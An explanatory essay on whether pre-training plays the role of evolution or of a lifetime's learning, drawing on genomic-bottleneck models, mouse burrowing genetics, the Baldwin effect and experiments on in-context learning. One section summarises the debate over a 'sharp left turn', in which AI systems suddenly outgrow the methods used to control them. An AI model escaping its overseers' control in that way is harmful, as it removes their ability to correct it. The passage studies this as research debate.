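Byrnes also worried that if pre-training played the role of evolution, developers would have to solve the same problem twice. Gradient descent would have to build an understanding of the world in the weights, and the finished network would then have to build one by a completely different method, using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading. He thought it more likely that developers would keep the original learning algorithm running while people used the system.

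Readers replied at the time that GPT-3's in-context learning was already a learning algorithm that an outer loop had found and no human had designed. Byrnes answered by comparing in-context learning to something people do without lasting changes to their brains. You have probably never seen a banana hat, but you would recognize one at once and know roughly how much it weighed, because you can combine what you know about bananas and hats. Learning linear algebra, by contrast, takes many new concepts that build on each other, and he thinks those have to be stored in a brain's synapses or a model's weights.

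### Whether imitation can pass on a learner

Byrnes (2026) turns this into an argument about pre-training in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. In the thought experiment, another network learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, and a transformer is trained to predict that network's next move at every stage, from beginner to expert. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it has to continue a learning history of this kind by itself.

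An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program could imitate a learner, because one of those programs is the learner itself. A real transformer can't consider so many, and it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in another network without changing any of its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up is to run it, which is no longer imitation. In a 2022 experiment in "algorithm distillation", Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on the histories of reinforcement learners. Byrnes mentions this as a possible counterexample but hesitates to take it at face value.

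He accepts that learning in context can imitate a small number of weight updates. A language model might even imitate someone who has just spent a month on introductory category theory. But he thinks it couldn't imitate the years a person spends building up a field that isn't in the training data. In terms of the coin models, he is saying that the family of things a language model can learn from context is too narrow, and that a longer context wouldn't widen it.

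Byrnes's test case is a model whose training text contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. Someone then puts textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that go beyond the books. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before producing the next token. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and it has to repeat this work for every new token.

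One commenter objected that the model can write notes. A conclusion reached in the last layer becomes text, which the first layer can use on the next step, so the number of steps isn't fixed. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that notes only make the textbook longer. But a model could learn to write notes that suit its own early layers, and his argument requires that no possible text would work, which is a strong claim to make without an experiment. The commenter did agree that current models would fail the test.

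A model's success at long tasks wouldn't change Byrnes's mind. Someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of nonstop reading, could complete a day's programming without learning anything new. His view therefore fits a wide range of impressive behaviour, and to test it fairly you would need to know what the training data left out.

### Pope's different conclusion

Pope, writing about safety, also thinks that training resembles a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become much more capable across many fields and existing methods of controlling them stop working. They often cite human history, since people came to dominate the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards. If pre-training is like evolution, a learner inside the model might become more capable just as suddenly.

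*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture, which passes on some of what people learn. Without culture, an animal's learning is lost when it dies. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution makes one small change to the balance of genes per generation. Pope estimates that even if only one part in ten thousand of the learning were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

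Developers spend most of their computing power on one large run that adjusts the weights directly, and they keep the weights, so they don't throw away a billion steps of learning for each step they retain. Pope concludes that a model has no comparable supply of discarded learning to draw on. He also rejects the argument that AI will depart from its developers' aims because humans departed from the "aim" of spreading their genes. In his view, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs in different environments, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when one trained system moves to a new environment.

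Language models do have an inner loop that developers discard, since what a model learns in a conversation is usually lost when the context ends. But even a million tokens of context is less than a thousandth of Pope's 1.2 billion updates, so his argument largely holds. He still allows that progress could become very fast if AI systems take over AI research or gather their own training data. He also thinks that a human lifetime is a better guide than evolution but still not a good one.

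*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in saying that evolution should have no place in forecasts of AI progress. It argues that people often learn from comparing things whose mechanisms partly differ, and that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparison. This objection seems fair, because knowing why one jump in capabilities happened weakens it as evidence for another but doesn't always make it worthless.

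Byrnes and Pope use similar mappings but reach different conclusions, neither of which follows from the mapping alone. Byrnes expects researchers to invent a learning algorithm that today's models lack, and worries about what goals it will have. Pope thinks that methods for keeping AI systems safe will mostly carry over as the systems improve.

### Questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is verbal. If learning means a lasting change to the weights, then nothing that happens in a context counts, and no experiment could show otherwise. But much of it depends on matters that researchers can investigate:

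- What do genomes carry? Byrnes's mapping requires a learning algorithm and some instincts but hardly any knowledge. Karpathy's comparison is stronger if newborn brains also have a detailed starting structure.
- Is in-context learning really learning? It might be task learning, or only task recognition.
- What makes training produce a learner? Byrnes's textbook argument suggests that knowledge will often crowd out learning, so it matters which data and training conditions prevent this.
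- Does pre-training need facts? The test is whether data that contain none still give a network a head start on language.
- Can developers remove the facts and keep the learner? Karpathy's cognitive core depends on it, while Mowshowitz expects thinking to suffer.
- Do models in use learn things that their training data did not contain? Sutton and Byrnes expect them to fail when a subject is new enough, however much they can do with familiar material.
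- Why do people need so much less data than language models? Evolution may have given people a better starting point or a better learning algorithm, or people may simply get richer data during their lives.

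## What a genome can carry

The claim that evolution passes on an algorithm and not knowledge usually rests on the small size of the genome. Patel, who raised this point with Karpathy, gives figures in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data AI systems need. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A genome that small can't hold anything like pre-trained weights, but it could still hold a good deal of knowledge in some other form.

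### The arithmetic

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes. Patel's figure is about four times as large because it uses a byte for each base. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording one bit for each, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome.

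One bit per synapse is too low an estimate, because it leaves out which neurons the synapse connects. The neuroscientist Zador includes this information in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Picking one target out of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

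Some animals have so few neurons that their genomes could specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair has about 91,000 entries. Its genome can hold around 200 million bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain. The human genome is only about thirty times larger, while the human brain has more than 300 million times as many neurons.

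So people and mice can't inherit their brains synapse by synapse. They may still inherit specific behaviour, because the calculation compares the genome with a complete list of connections, and a short rule can often replace a long list. Zador gives the example of a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which wires up a grid of any size, though he admits that such a brain would not be very interesting. His better example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That instruction fits in one sentence, and anyone with enough computing power can use it to produce a very skilled network.

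The genome's 0.78 gigabytes is also not small compared with what an animal might usefully know. One per cent of it could hold almost eight million characters of plain text, as much as several long novels. The name of Mongolia's capital, Ulaanbaatar, would take up 44 base pairs, so lack of space isn't why newborns don't know it. Natural selection favours a piece of information only if carrying it affects how many offspring an animal leaves, generation after generation, and knowing the names of capital cities has no such effect.

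### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues built a model of the bottleneck to find out how much skill can pass through it. The larger of its two networks, the p-network (for phenotype), does a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one, the g-network (for genome), generates the p-network's weights.

Each neuron in the digit-recognising p-network has a label of ten binary digits, representing the molecular tags on a real cell's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the connections. Since the g-network has far fewer weights than there are pairs, it can't store each connection separately and has to capture regularities in them.

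In each round, the p-network first trains briefly on the task. The g-network then trains to reproduce the resulting weights, and its approximation becomes the p-network's starting point for the next round. For digits, the researchers repeated this 500 times. They cared mainly about how well a freshly generated p-network performs before any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
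| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photos in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing at random would score 10% on each task. In the second row, 613 numbers generate a network with 636,010 parameters. For the video game BeamRider, performance before training stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of a digit network, its initial accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their typical sizes.

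Knowing what a 7 looks like is knowledge by any ordinary standard, and here it passes through a very narrow channel. More surprisingly, almost nothing except knowledge passed through. On the colour photos, the generated networks started at a higher level than networks with random weights but then improved along the same curve, as if they had started further along it. In this model, the genome passes on knowledge and not the learning algorithm, which is the reverse of how Patel describes evolution.

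The design made that result likely, though, because the researchers chose the learning rule in advance and optimised the g-network for performance before training. This left little opportunity for a better learner to develop. They propose letting the learning rules develop along with the wiring. Others have already tried something similar. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck to plasticity rules, which determine how connections change with experience.

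Shuvaev and colleagues also hoped that compression would keep what was generally useful and drop the rest, but the evidence for this is mixed. With a g-network trained on digits, the p-network learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. A g-network trained on the colour photos cut training on photos of house numbers from twenty passes through the data to about one. Copying all the weights directly gave the same gain, but the g-network had 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first of the nine layers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Early layers detect features that many kinds of picture share, so it makes sense that inheriting them helps.

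The benefit of compression was clearest in a simulated cheetah. Trained in the usual way, the cheetah often learned to tumble or slide along on its back, which earned as much reward as running. After 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both versions did badly at first, but the compressed one recovered much faster because it had no odd ways of moving to unlearn.

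The model imitates evolution poorly in one important way, because each round feeds trained weights back into the g-network, as if parents could write what they had learned into their genes. The researchers acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic but expect the net effect to be similar. The compression they reached also falls well short of 600,000-fold. They argue that larger networks should compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. A short genome could therefore address every neuron in a large brain, but useful brains may not be regular enough for a short genome to generate.

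More recent work suggests where the regularity might come from. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a network from copies of one module, adding a copy each time a memory task got harder. One task was to tell whether the last N digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Training the connections between modules directly required a number of weights proportional to N and to the square of the module size. When a small g-network generated those connections instead, the number of trained weights hardly grew with N. With small modules, the generated networks also withstood random damage better than the directly trained ones. Brains also contain many repeated circuits, and a genome needs to describe a repeated circuit only once.

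### Mice that have never seen sand

The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel to its nest, then a second tunnel that stops just below the surface, where the mouse can break out if a snake enters the burrow. Its close relative the deer mouse digs a short burrow with no escape tunnel. Zador notes that young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so the difference doesn't come from the parents' example.

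In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) tested captive-bred mice of two species. The mice had never touched sand or had a chance to dig. The researchers put them in enclosures with 700 kilograms of sand, then removed each mouse after two nights and made a cast of its burrow. Mice of each species had dug the burrow typical of that species.

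The researchers then crossed the two species. All the hybrids dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of their oldfield parent. The researchers next mated the hybrids with deer mice. Each mouse in this generation had an even chance of inheriting the oldfield version of any one gene, and so a one in eight chance of inheriting the oldfield versions of three unlinked genes. Of 272 mice, 36 dug full-length entrance tunnels, close to one in eight, and 46% dug escape tunnels, close to half. Consistent with these proportions, DNA analysis linked tunnel length to three regions of the genome, each of which added about 3 centimetres, and the escape tunnel to one other region.

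The cross can only detect differences between the species, so it doesn't show that a few genes encode a burrow. According to *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, all mice of this genus dig with the same rhythmic movements of head and limbs, so the cross can't reveal what produces those movements. The three regions for length explained only about 15% of the variation between mice, though Weber and colleagues estimate that this is more than half of the genetic part. Still, a handful of changes to an existing program was enough to add a second tunnel in the right place, which makes the genome's 0.78 gigabytes seem less of a limit.

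Newly hatched chicks, by contrast, inherit an ability to learn. As *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains, they can move about on their first day and don't need a caregiver, so an experimenter can control everything they see. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that after seeing three images of the first object of its life, each turned 15 degrees from the last, a chick could recognise the object from new angles. Similarity between the raw images couldn't explain this.

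No chick could have inherited knowledge of that particular object. It inherits something closer to a learning algorithm, with strong expectations about how objects change in appearance as they turn. Those expectations have limits, as does the any-coin model's assumption that order doesn't matter. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks succeeded with objects that had surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

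### How learned settings become innate

Evolution can also turn a learned skill into an innate one. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed how with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations is useful. Each connection has its own gene, which can set it correctly, set it incorrectly, or leave it to learning.

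Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and analysed why it behaves as it does. The first generation has 1,000 organisms, and on average a quarter of their genes are right, a quarter wrong and half learnable. Each organism gets 1,000 trials in its lifetime. In each trial it sets its learnable connections at random, and it stops if it hits on the good combination. Its expected number of offspring is proportional to its fitness:

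fitness = 1 + 19 × (trials left over ÷ 1,000)

Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, but nothing that the parents learned.

Without learning, an organism with 19 right genes does no better than one with none, so selection has nothing to work with until some organism gets all 20 right by chance. Learning changes this for any organism that has no wrong genes. The formula gives these averages:

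| Learnable genes (the rest are right) | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 |

The chance that an organism in the first generation has no wrong genes is 0.75²⁰, or about three in a thousand. Organisms that succeed have more offspring, so wrong genes become rarer. Among the organisms that remain, those with more right genes succeed sooner, so right genes start to replace learnable ones. Settings that earlier generations had to learn become innate, although no organism passes on what it learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

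The replacement was incomplete. In Belew's version, the population settled at about 70% right genes and 30% learnable ones and hardly changed over 500 generations. An organism with six learnable genes has only 64 combinations to try, so it loses little by learning them. Fixing one more gene would raise its fitness by about 3%. That advantage would normally matter over hundreds of generations, but the simulation had no mutation, so once the right form of a gene had disappeared by chance, it could not return. This probably helps explain the plateau.

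Whether evolution makes something innate depends on how much harm comes from learning it afresh, as well as on whether it stays constant. The useful combination never changed, so constancy alone would predict 20 innate settings. Shuvaev and colleagues model the harm as a risk of dying at each step, in proportion to the animal's error rate. If an animal that always erred had a 10% risk per step, one that was right 98% of the time would face a risk of 0.2%, and one that was right half the time would face 5%. At a 5% risk, half of the animals would be dead within 14 steps. A fear of predators is therefore worth inheriting even if an animal could learn it. The position of this year's fruit trees has to be learned, because it changes too quickly for evolution to encode it in genes.

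The amount of learning affects the speed of evolution too. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that the genes improved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning and slowly with none or too much. If every organism eventually learns the task perfectly, better genes make little difference.

Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case, in which a search without learning is hopeless. They say the effect matters little if evolution can reach a good design through small steps that each help, and that nobody knows how often it can. They also assume one gene per connection, which is not true of any real brain. Their simulation shows that evolution can turn what individuals learn into inherited knowledge, but it doesn't show how often this has happened.

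In this simulation, evolution keeps storing answers as long as doing so improves fitness. The small genome that Byrnes stresses would limit how many it can store, but selection doesn't favour learning for its own sake.

### Learning from scratch

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms must also be able to recognise the good combination when they find it. According to a footnote in the paper, this ability has to come before any benefit from learning. In machine learning, the loss function fills this role by defining what counts as doing well.

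According to Patel's essay, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that loss functions were the more significant thing evolution found. Patel guesses that evolution found good loss functions and good hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each learning step). He thinks something equivalent to training the weights then happens during a lifetime.

Byrnes holds a related view, that most of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. He means that its connections are at first no more useful to the animal than random weights, and become useful only through learning. Older regions, such as the brainstem and hypothalamus, supply instincts and rewards. In 2021 he guessed that specifying which parts of the cortex should predict what from what might take only hundreds or a few thousand bits.

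These ideas show how a small genome could produce elaborate behaviour without storing it. A mouse might be born with a liking for a certain kind of tunnel and work out how to dig one. The evidence from burrows weighs against this explanation, at least if the learning is slow. Weber and colleagues tested each mouse three times and found that the trial number had no significant effect on burrow length. But they made the first cast after two nights, and a mouse could have learned a good deal by then.

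Even if the mouse learns to dig from an inborn liking, a liking for a second tunnel that stops just short of the surface still contains information about the world, particularly about snakes. Likewise, a rat's innate aversion to fox urine contains accurate information about foxes, even if the rat has never met one. Calling the liking and the aversion loss functions specifies where in the brain this knowledge is, but the animal has still inherited it.

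None of this refutes Byrnes, who only denies that instincts come from the parts that learn from scratch. Evidence about the cortex would test his claim better, but it is harder to interpret. Zador reports that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see any, and that primates have a region of cortex devoted to faces. He infers that the cortex has innate scaffolding, which learning fills in with particular faces. But it could also be that a crude face detector outside the cortex directs the monkey's attention, and the cortex learns from the input it then receives. Similarly, rat pups form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, which could reflect either circuits already in place or very quick learning. Zador also notes that visual and auditory cortex have much the same wiring. This fits Byrnes's view at least as well as Zador's,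 since one would expect similar wiring if a single learning algorithm were running on different inputs.

### An algorithm and some knowledge

A mouse that prepares for snakes it has never met has knowledge in the same sense as a language model with an empty context, so the claim "Evolution gives the algorithm, not the knowledge" is false as stated. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as containing both innate priors and the mechanisms for learning, which fits the evidence better. The evidence is still consistent with the more cautious claim that an adult human's knowledge is mostly learned and could not have come from the genome in that form. That claim leaves open how much structure a newborn brain has. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that researchers still dispute the innate contribution to human abilities such as language, but disagree less about other animals.

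Evolution is more selective than pre-training about what it passes on. A pre-trained model starts work with all its weights, and so with facts that were true for one year or appeared on one website. Zador makes a similar point about transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task becomes the starting point for another. He suggests that a narrow channel, such as a genome, would favour general-purpose wiring and learning rules, since only those are worth the space. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human genome, and Zador wonders whether the small size of the human genome is an advantage.

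Zador also suggests calling the training of artificial networks on labelled examples "supervised evolution", because it has to do the work of both evolution and a lifetime's learning. The same could be said of pre-training. If so, Karpathy and Byrnes are each describing part of what pre-training does, and we can't tell from the size of the genome whether it produces an ability to learn.

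## Is in-context learning really learning?

If pre-training passes on an ability to learn, in-context learning is the obvious place to look for it. But examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers just by indicating which of its existing skills to use, as they did with "fromage". Researchers have tried to separate this task recognition from task learning by altering the examples, inventing tasks that no model has been trained on, and examining networks while they process a prompt.

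### Choosing among known tasks

When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this to the biographies in pre-training text, which tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer early on what kind of document it is reading, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call a concept. A list of examples also provides evidence about a concept, although no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

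The mathematics is the same as for the coin models, with concepts in place of coins. After *n* examples, the evidence for a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example, which is negative if the wrong concept fits worse. If *r* is −0.5, twenty examples favor the right concept by a factor of about 22,000. The unnatural jumps between examples add noise, but Xie and colleagues proved that the evidence still favors the right concept if each example provides more evidence about it than the jumps can obscure.

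They tested this on artificial text generated from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a simple random generator that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each. They trained small networks on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when the training data contained only one concept or when the prompts came from five new concepts.

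The experiment also bears on why larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from examples. They might simply have stored more skills. In the experiment, however, every network trained on the same five concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, networks with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text, but the 12-layer network reached 81% accuracy from examples and the 16-layer network reached 85%. Larger networks can apparently get better at using a prompt without knowing more tasks.

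The proof, however, assumes that the right concept is among those in the pre-training data, so it could not have shown a model learning a new one. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, similarly assume that pre-training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that a model can then pick up one of these tasks from a limited number of examples, and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. That conclusion fits their setting, but whether it describes language models depends on how varied the tasks in ordinary text are, and only experiments on real models can show that.

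### Examples with the wrong answers

If a model learns a task from examples, the answers in those examples ought to matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers with random ones. For instance, a prompt might contain sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative" at random, followed by a review for the model to label.

The experiments used six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3 and one other model were tested on only six of the datasets because of cost. Correct examples usually improved the answers much more than random labels reduced them. Replacing the correct labels with random ones typically lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple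 choice.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups, and when either the labels or the texts were removed, the models did about as badly as they did with no examples. The models could already tell which reviews were positive, and the prompt seems to have conveyed what sort of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

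Random labels are a weaker test than they look, though, because about half of them are right when there are only two options. Suppose an ideal learner starts out a million to one in favour of the usual meaning of "positive" over the reverse, and assumes that 90% of labels follow whichever rule is true. Eight right labels and eight wrong ones cancel out exactly, so it keeps the usual meaning. A good learner with sensible expectations would therefore ignore random labels.

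Suppose the ideal learner instead sees sixteen labels, all reversed. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed rule by nine, so together they multiply them by 9¹⁶, or nearly two thousand trillion. The odds end up at about two billion to one in favour of the reversed rule, and the learner would call good reviews negative.

Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In tasks with two labels, this consistently reverses the rule, so a model that had learned the reversed rule would have scored below chance against the usual answers, but the models didn't. On a mixed set of classification tasks, GPT-J, which has six billion weights, lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples. MetaICL, a smaller model, kept 92% of its improvement. These results are better evidence against task learning than the results with random labels.

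Random labels lowered MetaICL's score by less than a point, which is odd because its developers had given it extra training specifically in learning from examples. Min and colleagues suggest that this training made the model more likely to use the easiest features of a prompt, such as its layout, and to ignore the harder connection between texts and labels. This fits Byrnes's worry that training meant to reward learning will often reward knowledge instead.

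Some results differ greatly from the average. On one set of financial phrases, GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels than with correct ones. Min and colleagues also report that correct labels may matter more for artificial tasks than for the natural ones they used, and that Kim and colleagues (2022) found a substantial drop in performance when they reversed the labels.

### Larger models and unfamiliar labels

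Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2023) ran the reversed-label test on a wider range of model sizes, including several versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion weights. The small models mostly kept to the usual meanings of the labels. The largest followed the reversed labels often enough that their accuracy, scored against the usual labels, fell well below chance. This would not happen if a model only recognised the task as sentiment classification.

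A second test replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". Pre-training doesn't link "foo" to positive reviews, so the model has to get the connection from the prompt. Larger models did this better too. Further training to follow instructions made models better at using unrelated labels but less likely to follow reversed ones, because it also strengthened their reliance on the words' usual meanings.

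Pan and colleagues (2023) used similar changes to measure task recognition and task learning separately. When the labels are chosen at random from the usual set, the model can improve only by recognising the task. When abstract symbols replace the labels, the model loses most of the clues about the task and has to learn the mapping from inputs to symbols. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Small models could already recognise tasks, and this ability changed little with model size or the number of examples. Performance with abstract symbols improved with both.

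The large models still learned fairly little in these tests. To follow reversed labels, a model uses its stored knowledge for the difficult part, judging whether a review is favourable, and learns from the prompt only that the labels are swapped. With "foo" and "bar", it learns from the prompt which word stands for which category. Both count as task learning because training didn't contain these mappings, but the model already had most of the knowledge it needed to apply them.

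Among other tasks, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked models to decide which of two people had written a private message, a task whose answers the models could not have memorized in pre-training. Models from the LLaMA and Falcon families improved as they got more examples. Kossen and colleagues also measured the probabilities the models assigned to answers, and found that giving the examples random labels nearly always made a difference, even when accuracy alone would not have shown it.

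They also found that, with reversed labels, the models moved towards the new rule but levelled off at worse performance than with ordinary labels, and more examples did not close the gap. The models of that time gave the context too little weight, as the coding models did with Karpathy's program.

### Rules over meaningless symbols

Film reviews are full of clues to the right answer. De Wynter (2025) removed such clues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* by using nine computer science tasks written in arbitrary symbols. One was to decide whether a string of binary digits had an even number of zeros. Others were to check a route through a maze or a vending machine's final balance. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, with or without a description of the task. Each of four models made 1.89 million predictions.

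In these results, blind guessing would score 50%, and the most a model could expect was about 95%, since de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items to detect memorised answers:

| Task | Best language model | Best conventional method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 96% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 94% | 84% |
| Check a series of stack operations | 92% | 72% |
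| Even number of zeros | 90% | 95% |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 77% | 72% |

The conventional methods were standard learning programs such as decision trees, trained from scratch on each task. Averaged over all four, the language models did worse than these methods on about half the tasks compared. But the conventional methods had a training set of 2,000 examples, whereas a prompt held at most 100, so the language models learned rather efficiently for the number of examples they were given.

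The models' average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, which is more than the usual talk of "a few examples" suggests. Some of the improvement came from learning how to format answers. An answer in the wrong format counted as wrong, so average accuracy on yes-or-no tasks could start near 20% and rise as the models learned the format. Most of the best prompts also described the task in words rather than relying on examples alone. The clearest case of learning from examples alone was a maze task in which the models decided whether some moves joined two parts of a path. With 100 examples and no description, they averaged 77%.

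In another test, de Wynter replaced the words of the description with random ones. Scores started low, then came close to those of the ordinary prompts as the number of examples grew. So by then, much of the models' performance came from the examples. Unlike in the film reviews, the models had little other information to use.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that it isn't robust. Accuracy fell as test items became less like the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy also differed by up to 31 points between similar tasks. But De Wynter's strict definition requires a learner to succeed on new items from any distribution, while learning theory usually requires success only on items from the same distribution as the examples. Conventional methods such as decision trees also got worse on unfamiliar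 items in every task except counting zeros, yet people still agree that they learn.

The four models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were old by the time de Wynter revised the paper in February 2026. The study also excluded reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. De Wynter expects these to do better but to remain inconsistent. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng et al., 2025) examined how written-out working affects learning from examples, and it did include reasoning models. It found that these models, though strong at abstract reasoning, did not fully overcome the limitations of written-out working.

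Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, removed more of the familiar material. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every digit. They gave examples of each rule to Qwen3, a family of language models, and to Evo2, a family of models pre-trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA. For each trial, they picked new symbols at random to stand for 0 and 1. Accuracy in both families rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples.

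Evo2 cannot have recognised these tasks from textbooks or program code. After one example, it did worse than a program that always guesses the most common output, and it became useful only after many examples. It was best at copying and at changes to neighbouring digits, while Qwen3 was better at rules that depended on a single digit or on a summary of the whole string. DNA contains many repeated and reversed stretches, so Evo2 may have been using patterns it learned from DNA.

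Either way, neither family could have succeeded without already favouring some rules over others. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible functions from eight-digit binary strings to eight-digit binary strings, and a few dozen examples leave almost all of them open. A model that gets the next string right must favour simple rules, and that preference can only have come from its design and its training.

Such preferences can be limiting. Wang et al. (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, found that a small network trained on several known functions tends to apply whichever one gives the lowest error on the new task, much as the two-coin model does. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) extends the theoretical analysis of error to new tasks drawn from a different distribution from the training tasks. Niu et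 al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but isn't an independent symbolic algorithm.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers have found a mechanism inside networks for each kind of in-context learning. Both mechanisms use attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then adds up the values from that position and earlier ones, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the position's query, and passes the sum on to later layers.

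Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a story introduces a character called Vex Torrin, and "Vex" appears again some pages later. If each name is one token, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Torrin" next.

1. In an early layer, a different head has already copied information from each token to the one after it. The position of the first "Torrin" therefore carries the information that "Vex" came before it.
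2. At the second "Vex", the induction head computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Vex".
3. The best match is the first "Torrin", so the head takes most of its value from there.
4. That value raises the probability of "Torrin" as the next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because the first step must finish before the second can use its result. It works for names that never appeared together in training, so the pairing comes entirely from the context. By the definition used here, it is a very limited learning algorithm, which predicts that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. Breslow and colleagues point out that this kind of copying, which others had found in DNA models, doesn't show that a model can infer a rule and apply it to a new case.

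Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, look more like recognition. The researchers gave models prompts with several examples of one task, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings, and recorded what the attention heads produced. A few heads had most of the effect on the answer. The researchers averaged each of these heads' outputs over many prompts, then added the averages together to get a single list of numbers, the function vector. When they added this vector to the model's internal state during a prompt with no examples, the model tended to give the opposite of whatever word it received. The vector acts as an instruction to perform the task, while the knowledge of which words are opposites stays in the weights.

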